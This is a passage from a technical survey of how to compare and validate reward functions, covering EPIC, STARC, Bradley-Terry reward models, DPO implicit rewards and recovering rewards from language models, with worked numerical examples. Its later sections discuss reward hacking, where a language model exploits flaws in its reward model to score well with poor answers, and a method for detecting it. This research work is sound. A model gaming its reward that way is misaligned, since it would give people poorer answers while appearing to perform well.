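The simplest measure subtracts one reward from the other, state by state, but it can give a smaller error to the reward that leads to bad decisions. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 12 and 16, as in the three-state world. Recovered rewards of 0, 1 and 3 are correct up to shift and scale, yet they are wrong by 10, 11 and 13. Recovered rewards of 10, 15 and 16 are wrong only in B, by 3, but they rank B above an even chance of A or C, when B's true reward is 12 and the true average of A and C is 13.

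A more common approach is to train a policy on the recovered reward and score it with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that a correct reward can fail the test because training went badly, while a wrong reward can pass because the mistake doesn't affect behavior in the test environment. For example, recovered rewards of 1, 0 and 3 for A, B and C still send the agent to C, and the planner wrongly chooses A over B only if C closes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures by strictness and places this kind among the least strict, because it only requires the best action to match.

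Gleave and colleagues' results show how much training can distort a comparison between rewards. In a simulated maze, policies trained on the true reward scored −6.59 on average after a wall moved, while policies trained on a reward learned from preferences scored −5.04. No policy can score higher than the best policy for the true reward, so the difference must come from the training.

### EPIC step by step

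Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the rewards directly, without training anything. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and has three steps.

The first step removes potential shaping by putting each reward into a canonical form. Let $X$ and $Y$ be states and $U$ an action, all drawn at random and independently. Then

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',U,Y) - R(s,U,Y) - \gamma R(X,U,Y)\big]$$

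Shaping with a potential $P$ lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by $P(s)$, so it lowers their average by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so $P(s)$ cancels. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant shift.

In the two-state world, where the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B and the discount factor is 0.5, the true and shaped rewards get the same canonical form:

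| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in A | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Remain in B | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| B to A | 1 | −3 | −0.25 |

For a state-only reward the formula becomes much simpler. The reward of the current state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = \gamma\big(R(s') - \bar R\big)$$

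where $\bar R$ is the average reward over all states. The canonical form is just the centred reward of the state the agent enters, multiplied by the discount factor.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores the shift and any positive scale. The third step converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

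$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

If the collection contains every move in the three-state world equally often, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between two lists of state rewards. Subtracting the mean from rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3. Doing the same to 10, 12 and 16 gives −8/3, −2/3 and 10/3, which is twice the first list, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Rewards of 0, 2 and 3 become −5/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Multiplying these by the matching values in the first list and adding the products gives 13/3, and the squares in each list add up to 14/3. The correlation is therefore 13/14, or about 0.93, and the distance is about 0.19.

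The table shows all three measures for five recovered rewards. The subtraction column gives the square root of the summed squared differences. The agent starts in A.

| Recovered rewards of A, B, C | Subtraction | Return lost by the best plan | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 19.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 19.2 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 10, 15, 16 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
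| 1, 0, 3 | 19.8 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 0, −1, −3 | 25.1 | 6 | −1 | 1 |

Only EPIC separates the first row, which has the right spacing, from the next three, which do not.

### How EPIC did in experiments

Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written rewards for a point that moves along a line towards a target. For pairs that differed only by shaping and scale, EPIC gave distances below 0.001. A distance based on the correlation between whole-episode total rewards was 0.56 for one such pair, because episodes began in different places and shaping changes the total by an amount that depends on the start. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same rewards took over four hours.

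They then tested learned rewards in the maze. The table gives each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward when the transitions came from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give the average true score of policies trained on each reward; higher is better.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixed | Score, original maze | Score, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
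| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from true reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

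Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance in the original maze also scored well in both mazes. The state-only adversarial method did much worse here than in Fu and colleagues' experiment with a moved maze wall, where it nearly matched training on the true reward. Yet the policy that the method trained alongside its reward scored −5.43 in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was reasonable on the steps this policy took but unreliable elsewhere. Given both sets of experiments, it is hard to say how well the method transfers.

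The last reward, designed to fool the test, equals the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance computed from the expert's transitions was only 0.00005. But policies trained on this reward did about as badly as any in the table.

The choice of transitions matters for the two-state agent as well. Suppose the observer attaches the shaped rewards to the buttons "stay" and "switch", as in the example with swapped controls. On the steps possible under the original controls, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0. After someone swaps the controls in A, the correlation over the steps now possible is −0.6 and the distance is 0.89. To test whether a reward will still match the true one after a change, a tester has to include the steps the change makes possible.

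### The bound on lost return

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret, which is the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the recovered reward, then

$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $G_R$ is the expected return under the true reward and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of that reward. $K$ is larger when the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that the two policies take. The bound also holds in untested environments, as long as the distribution covers the steps the two policies would take there.

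The bound's value can be too large to be useful. For the rewards 0, 2 and 3 in the three-state world, $K$ is 9, the root-mean-square true reward is 12.9, and the bound is about 700, although no policy that starts in A can lose more than 6. The theorem still guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the distance does.

### What STARC changes

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) argues that this guarantee is too weak because it compares the loss with the size of the reward, when it should compare it with the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Adding 1,000 to every reward in the three-state world changes no decision but raises the bound to about 55,000. The paper also shows that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment, so a large distance need not mean that the rewards disagree about which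 policies are better.

Unlike EPIC, the STARC distances from the previous section also ignore reward moved between possible next states if the average stays the same. Instead of searching for the smallest equivalent reward, a tester can fix any policy $\pi$, compute its values $V^\pi$ under the reward in question, and use

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

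where $S'$ is the next state that action $a$ actually leads to. In the two-state world, a policy that picks at random gives −0.25 and 0.25 again.

The guarantee now has two sides. Consider every pair of policies in which the recovered reward rates the second at least as high as the first. Let $W$ be the largest true return that anyone could lose by moving from the first to the second, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns. For any STARC distance $d$ there are positive constants $L$ and $U$, which don't depend on the two rewards, such that

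$$L\,d \;\le\; W \;\le\; U\,d$$

A small STARC distance between the recovered and true rewards is sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both properties differs from STARC only by bounded factors.

In the three-state world, STARC can give the same distances as EPIC, so the bounds are easy to check. Under rewards of 0, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, always going to B scores the same as going to C two-thirds of the time and to A otherwise. Under the true rewards, the mixture yields 14 per step and always going to B yields 12. Switching from the mixture to B therefore loses 2 out of a possible 6, so $W$ is 33%. For the five rewards in the earlier table, $W$ rises with the distance, from 0 to 33%, 50%, 56% and 100%.

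Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound the loss from below in every environment, because no reward can cause a loss if the next state is random whatever the agent does. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the transition probabilities, so the bound holds only for those probabilities. On the slippery grid, for example, STARC treats the two reward functions that both average 1 as equal, but EPIC doesn't. The two are equivalent while the grid stays slippery, but the difference between them becomes relevant if the floor is dried. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used, which works if the tester can at least sample from that environment.

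"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compares 223 measures of the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Changing how size was measured raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while an unsuitable choice lowered EPIC's to 0.052. For a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the distance had to be estimated from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, was estimated at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, with 1.26 for a reward that added a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. An estimate like this can rank candidates but can't show that any of them is close to the true reward.

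### When the data cover few transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages over steps between all pairs of states, including impossible steps, where a learned reward can't be expected to be sensible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic steps. In Skalse and colleagues' comparison, DARD did about as well as EPIC, with a correlation of 0.782.

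Missing transitions can also make EPIC's canonical rewards unreliable. On a grid of 100 squares there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, tested how such gaps affect EPIC. They gave the same reward to every step among eight states, added random shaping with potentials no larger than 20 in size, and computed the canonical reward of one step 1,000 times. The result should always be 0, and it was when the sample included every transition. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

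SRRD adds terms to the canonical form so that it relies more on transitions the sample is likely to contain. The SRRD paper also criticizes STARC for needing value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. That criticism is valid for large environments, but STARC's stronger guarantee makes it the better choice in small ones, where exact values are easy to compute.

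### Checks when nobody knows the true reward

Every distance described so far needs a true reward to compare with, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for datasets that contain one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) still rely on a known reward in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They learn rewards for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving, and score each by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matches the known reward's.

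Such a score measures how well a method works on simulated cases. It applies to a person only if the person chooses roughly as the simulated agents did, and the distance can't test that. There are still several ways to partly check rewards inferred from people.

#### Rankings by people

The score that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use can also compare a reward with a person's ranking instead of with the known reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Without ties, it is the share of pairs of trajectories that the person and the reward rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently.

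In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who prefers staying parked to the gamble but otherwise shares the ranking disagrees on one of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Including gambles tests the spacing of the outcomes as well as their order.

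All the trajectories must have the same distribution of starting states, or shaping can change the score. In one study, 11 practitioners chose a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often with access to the coefficient than with only the reward functions. The study is small, and the check assumes that a person's rankings express what they want.

#### Held-out anchors

Two anchors fix the scale and shift, and any others can test the mapping. An experimenter could create such anchors by paying participants known amounts in some states, as long as the participants value money roughly in proportion to the amount.

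Anchors test a recovered reward only at the states they cover, so the reward could match at every anchor and still be badly wrong at another state. It therefore helps to choose anchors at states where an error would do serious harm.

#### Predictions in new environments

The true and myopic rewards fit the two-state agent's original behaviour equally well. After the controls in A are swapped, the true reward predicts that the agent will go from A to B 73% of the time, and the myopic reward predicts 27%. The tester can count these moves without knowing the true reward, and in 20 choices at A would expect about 15 moves to B under the true reward and 5 under the myopic one.

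The new environment has to offer a comparison that the old one didn't. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe a way to choose such an environment. They judge a reward by its largest loss across a list of environments, which again requires knowing the true reward, but their rule for choosing the next environment uses only the current estimate. The rule picks the environment where behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. A tester could use the same rule to choose a demanding test if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the noise level is known.

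#### Agreement between methods

Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards recovered by different methods or from different data, since a larger group is more likely to be right. This helps to the extent that the methods make different mistakes. Methods that all assume noisy maximisation would agree on the wrong reward for an agent that minimises the reversed reward.

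## Rewards learned from and recovered from language models

Developers of language models infer rewards from people's choices on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on choices between pairs of answers to a prompt, and then train the language model further so that its answers score highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related. More recently, researchers have also tried to recover the reward behind a trained language model from its answers.

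### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)}$$

This is the noisy-choice model for a single choice between two options, with the noise level set to 1. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

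*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from assumptions about the people who compare the answers. Each answer has a true score, each person adds a personal bias to it, and the person picks the answer with the higher total. The result is the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, and an older model by Thurstone if it follows a normal distribution.

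The choice between these distributions affects the spacing of the scores. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 88% of the time, and A to C 98.2% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the score gaps are 2 and 4, so C is twice as far below A as B is. Under Thurstone's model the gaps are 1.18 and 2.10, a ratio of 1.8. A direct comparison of B and C could help decide between the models, but in typical reward-model data each answer appears in only one comparison.

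As with any noisy chooser, the unit of the scores depends on how consistently people choose. Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the model fits best when it scores all three equally and predicts 50% for each pair. Lambert adds that people's preferences may drift as they label many examples, and that how the options are displayed on screen influences their choices.

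### One unknown constant for each prompt

Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt. The difference between two answers to the same prompt becomes

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

so every predicted choice stays the same. The table gives two sets of scores that predict the same choices.

| Prompt | Answer | Scores | Scores with 5 added for the poem |
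|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Better | 3 | 3 |
| Medical question | Worse | 1 | 1 |
| Request for a poem | Better | 2 | 7 |
| Request for a poem | Worse | 0 | 5 |

In both columns, people prefer the better answer 88% of the time, but the better medical answer outscores both poems in the first column and neither in the second. With 1,000 prompts there are 1,000 such constants, and only one of them is the harmless shift of the whole scale. The day-and-night world had the same problem because the animal never chose between a day state and a night state.

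When comparisons connect all the items, fixing one constant is enough to determine their scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes it by requiring the scores to add up to zero. Sun and colleagues describe a public "arena" in which people compared the answers of 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. The scores there are for the models themselves, and each model is compared with many others.

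The prompt constants don't matter when someone uses the scores to choose among answers to one prompt. They don't affect RLHF training in principle either, because the language model doesn't choose its prompts, just as the hiker doesn't choose the weather. They matter when someone applies one threshold to all prompts. With a threshold of 4, someone using the scores in the second column would accept the worse poem and reject the better medical answer.

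*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score isn't the probability that an answer is correct, and recommends calibrating scores before using them to block unsafe answers or route questions. The calibration needs to take the prompt into account, because a formula that converts scores to probabilities in the same way for every prompt would still rate the worse poem above the better medical answer. Rho and Lee's option of rejecting all the answers provides the missing zero point for each prompt.

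In practice a neural network computes the scores from the text, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants. These constants come from the network's structure and training, since people's choices contain no information about them. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the learned scores approach the true ones up to a single constant. But their bound concerns the kind of pairs people compared, so if nobody compared answers to different prompts, it doesn't guarantee the right difference between their scores.

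They recommend asking people to compare answers to different prompts because such answers usually differ more in quality, so people should make fewer mistakes. In one of their examples, people label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the variance of the scores raises this to 72.5%. This argument relies on the doubtful assumption that people can compare a poem with a diagnosis as reliably as they can compare two poems when the gap in quality is the same. Comparing answers across prompts would also link the prompts and remove the separate constant for each one, though that is not why they recommend it.

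Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any increasing function of the true reward picks the same best answer. This is true when a program generates several answers and keeps the best. But RLHF usually penalises the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour, and the sizes of the gaps between rewards then matter too, as they do for gambles. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and the penalty has weight 1. A model fully trained on rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives the best answer 84% of the time, compared with 71% for rewards of 0, 2 and 3.

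### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

These percentages come from a formula for the best policy under such a penalty. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the language model before training, called the reference model, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

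where dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving only the probabilities that the two language models give to the two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this result to train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In this method, known as DPO, the first term on the right is the implicit reward.

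The table shows what the implicit reward leaves out. In this example, each prompt has only two possible answers, which are equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta = 1$.

| True rewards | Probabilities after training | Implicit rewards | Prompt term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% and 12% | 0.57 and −1.43 | 1.43 |
| 12 and 10 | 88% and 12% | 0.57 and −1.43 | 11.43 |
| 5 and 5 | 50% and 50% | 0 and 0 | 5 |
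| −5 and −5 | 50% and 50% | 0 and 0 | −5 |

An answer with a true reward of 5 gets an implicit reward of 0, while one with a true reward of 2 gets 0.57. The prompt term is a kind of average of the rewards for the reference model's answers to that prompt, weighted towards the better answers. Ignoring the prompt term sets this average to zero for every prompt. This choice of zero point is a convention, and it is correct only if the reference model does equally well on all prompts.

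The reward's scale is also undetermined, because $\beta$ has the same role here as the noise level $\lambda$. An observer who has the two models but doesn't know $\beta$ can recover only $r/\beta$, up to the prompt constant.

The constant is also related to potential shaping. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action, and the prompt plus the text so far is a state. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) studies models trained to imitate example texts and shows that, without discounting, a token's log-probability equals its reward plus a shaping term. When the log-probabilities are summed over a complete answer, the shaping terms cancel except for one that depends on the prompt. The sums can therefore be used to compare the rewards of complete answers to the same prompt, but the log-probability of a single token mixes reward with shaping.

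### Does learning only from differences waste information?

In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) criticise RLHF and DPO for modelling only the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. They argue that this neglects the true reward of each text and the rewards of its intermediate steps, and so uses too little of the training data. They think modelling only the difference can also lead to reward hacking, where a language model exploits flaws in its reward model to get high scores for poor answers.

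Their alternative, AVA, treats the texts as demonstrations. A network estimates a probability distribution over the reward at each token, together with the long-run worth $Q$ of each possible next token. Training makes the demonstrated tokens likely, keeps this distribution close to one chosen in advance (the prior), and requires the rewards to agree with the changes in $Q$ from one token to the next. AVA-p, the version for paired data, also makes the rejected texts less likely, while AVA-d learns from the chosen texts alone.

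The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method scored the chosen text above the rejected one. The reward models started from two small language models, GPT-2 and BART. Preference Transformer is an earlier method that learns from differences but weights parts of the text differently.

| Data and starting model | Bradley-Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA-p | AVA-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
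| Harmlessness, GPT-2 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Harmlessness, BART | 69.0 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-2 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Helpfulness, BART | 67.6 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| Summaries, BART | 59.3 | 56.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 |

AVA-p beat Bradley-Terry in all six cases, by 0.25 to 7.28 percentage points. The gains were much smaller when Cai and colleagues used the reward models to train a larger language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In head-to-head comparisons on helpfulness, AVA-p won 1.8% of the time, lost 1.0% and tied the rest. On harmlessness it won 9.2% and lost 9.1%, and on summaries it won 18.5% and lost 15.2%.

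These results support the claim that AVA-p orders answers somewhat better. They don't show that it finds the true reward of a single text, because adding the same constant to the rewards of both texts in a pair leaves the accuracy unchanged. AVA-p still includes a training term that favors a larger reward difference between the chosen and rejected texts. Preference Transformer achieved part of the gain in most cases without modelling each text separately, so the improvement may come from looking at intermediate steps.

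The experiments that remove one part of AVA-p at a time gave odd results, which are weak evidence about which part helps until someone explains or repeats them. In five of the six cases, removing the difference term gave the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as removing the weights on different tokens. Another reduced version of AVA-p, which still uses the rejected texts, matches AVA-d just as closely.

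The criticism combines two complaints, one about the prompt constant and one about the chosen texts. People's choices between answers to the same prompt contain no information about the prompt constant, so a method loses nothing by ignoring it. If AVA assigns an absolute level, that level comes from its other assumptions, including the prior. The second complaint is reasonable, because the chosen texts contain information beyond the fact that they won, and Bradley-Terry training ignores it.

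The missing constant can't cause reward hacking, because adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer scores highest. Reward hacking requires errors in the differences between scores, such as scoring long answers too high relative to short ones. Cai and colleagues don't measure reward hacking directly, but they could have tracked whether true quality fell as training raised the learned score.

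### Recovering a reward from a language model's answers

An outsider who wants to know what a company trained its language model to do may have access to the model's answers but not to the reward model. To test methods for inferring the reward from the answers, researchers train a language model on a reward they know and try to recover it.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to recover rewards from language models, using two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used a toxicity classifier as the true reward and trained the models to write less toxic text. They then fitted a new reward to pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, treating the non-toxic text as the expert's. The method pushes the non-toxic text's score above the toxic text's by a margin, with a heavier penalty when the order is wrong.

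They first tried this on 500 short sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]". The recovered reward correctly identified 90% of the examples in the target class, and 75% of the examples it put in that class belonged there. Its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was only 0.40. If there were no ties, the two rewards ordered 70% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

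The main experiment tested the recovered rewards on 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic. They classified 84.2% correctly with the smaller language model and 88.5% with the larger, slightly more than the true reward did. Higher accuracy is good in a toxicity classifier, but here it shows that the recovered rewards are not exact copies, because exact copies would make the same mistakes as the true reward. And because the method learns by contrasting toxic and non-toxic text, an ordinary classifier might do as well without revealing anything about how the language model was trained.

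Training on the recovered reward also reduced toxicity. For the smaller language model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% that training on the true reward achieved. For the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, and training on the true reward lowered it only to 22.2%. When the reward was recovered badly, training on it raised the smaller model's probability of toxic text to 16.5%.

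So the early study shows that the recovered rewards classify text correctly and, in the toy test, weakly agree with the true reward in order. It doesn't show that their proportions are correct. Joselowitz and colleagues recovered eight rewards that classified about equally well but differed in size, with some scoring non-toxic text high and others scoring toxic text strongly negative. They see this variety as useful because it may reflect different human preferences. But all eight came from successive stages of one training run with one true reward, so the differences are better explained by the method's ability to return any of several rewards that fit equally well.

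Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, used larger language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and five known reward models. For each of 50,000 prompts, they took one answer from the language model after RLHF and four from the same model before RLHF. They trained a separate network to score the answers and pick out the one from the trained model, with each answer's probability of being picked proportional to the exponential of its score.

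The network best picks out the RLHF model's answer when it scores each answer by how much more likely RLHF made it. By the formula used for DPO, this score equals the true reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues prove that this constant cannot be determined. The argument requires that RLHF reached the best policy for its reward and penalty. If training stopped early, the recovered reward describes how behaviour changed and may differ from the reward that caused the change.

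| Measure | Range over the five reward models | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which of two answers is better | 83.8–87.8% | Order |
| Spearman correlation | 0.81–0.89 | Order |
| Pearson correlation | 0.86–0.91 | Order and proportions |
| Overlap of the top 10% of answers | 88.9–93.2% | Selection of the best answers |

This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on toxic and non-toxic text. The recovered reward gets the order mostly right, and the Pearson correlations suggest that the proportions are roughly right too. But a correlation of 0.91 doesn't rule out mistakes. In the three-state world, rewards of 0, 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.93 with the true rewards and still led to the wrong choice between B and a gamble.

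Beigi and colleagues also don't say whether they calculated the correlations within each prompt or across all prompts together. The table illustrates why this matters with two prompts and two answers to each.

| Prompt and answer | True reward | Recovered reward 1 | Recovered reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, answer 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| First prompt, answer 2 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Second prompt, answer 1 | 11 | 13 | 1 |
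| Second prompt, answer 2 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Pearson correlation across prompts | | 0.92 | −0.92 |

Recovered reward 1 scores the worse answer higher for both prompts, yet its correlation with the true reward is 0.92. Recovered reward 2 differs from the true reward only by a constant for each prompt, which the method cannot determine, yet its correlation is −0.92. A correlation across prompts could therefore make the recovery look better or worse than it is. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt and averaging the results would avoid this problem.

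Beigi and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the prompt constants. They retrained the original language model on the recovered reward and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the model trained on the true reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good. But both models were trained from the same starting model with the same settings. A weaker penalty, which lets the language model move further from its old answers, would be a harder test, because the recovered reward would have to score answers unlike those it learned from.

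Beigi and colleagues use the method to find reward hacking. They split the recovered score into contributions from separate features of the text, such as padding or unnecessary refusals, and flag features that add unusually much to the scores of known examples of hacking. The prompt constant can interfere because a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, can have any weight without affecting how well the network picks out the trained model's answers. If most of the known examples concern medicine, the method might flag the topic of medicine instead of the fault in the answers. Comparing hacked and honest answers to the same prompts would cancel the topic's contribution.
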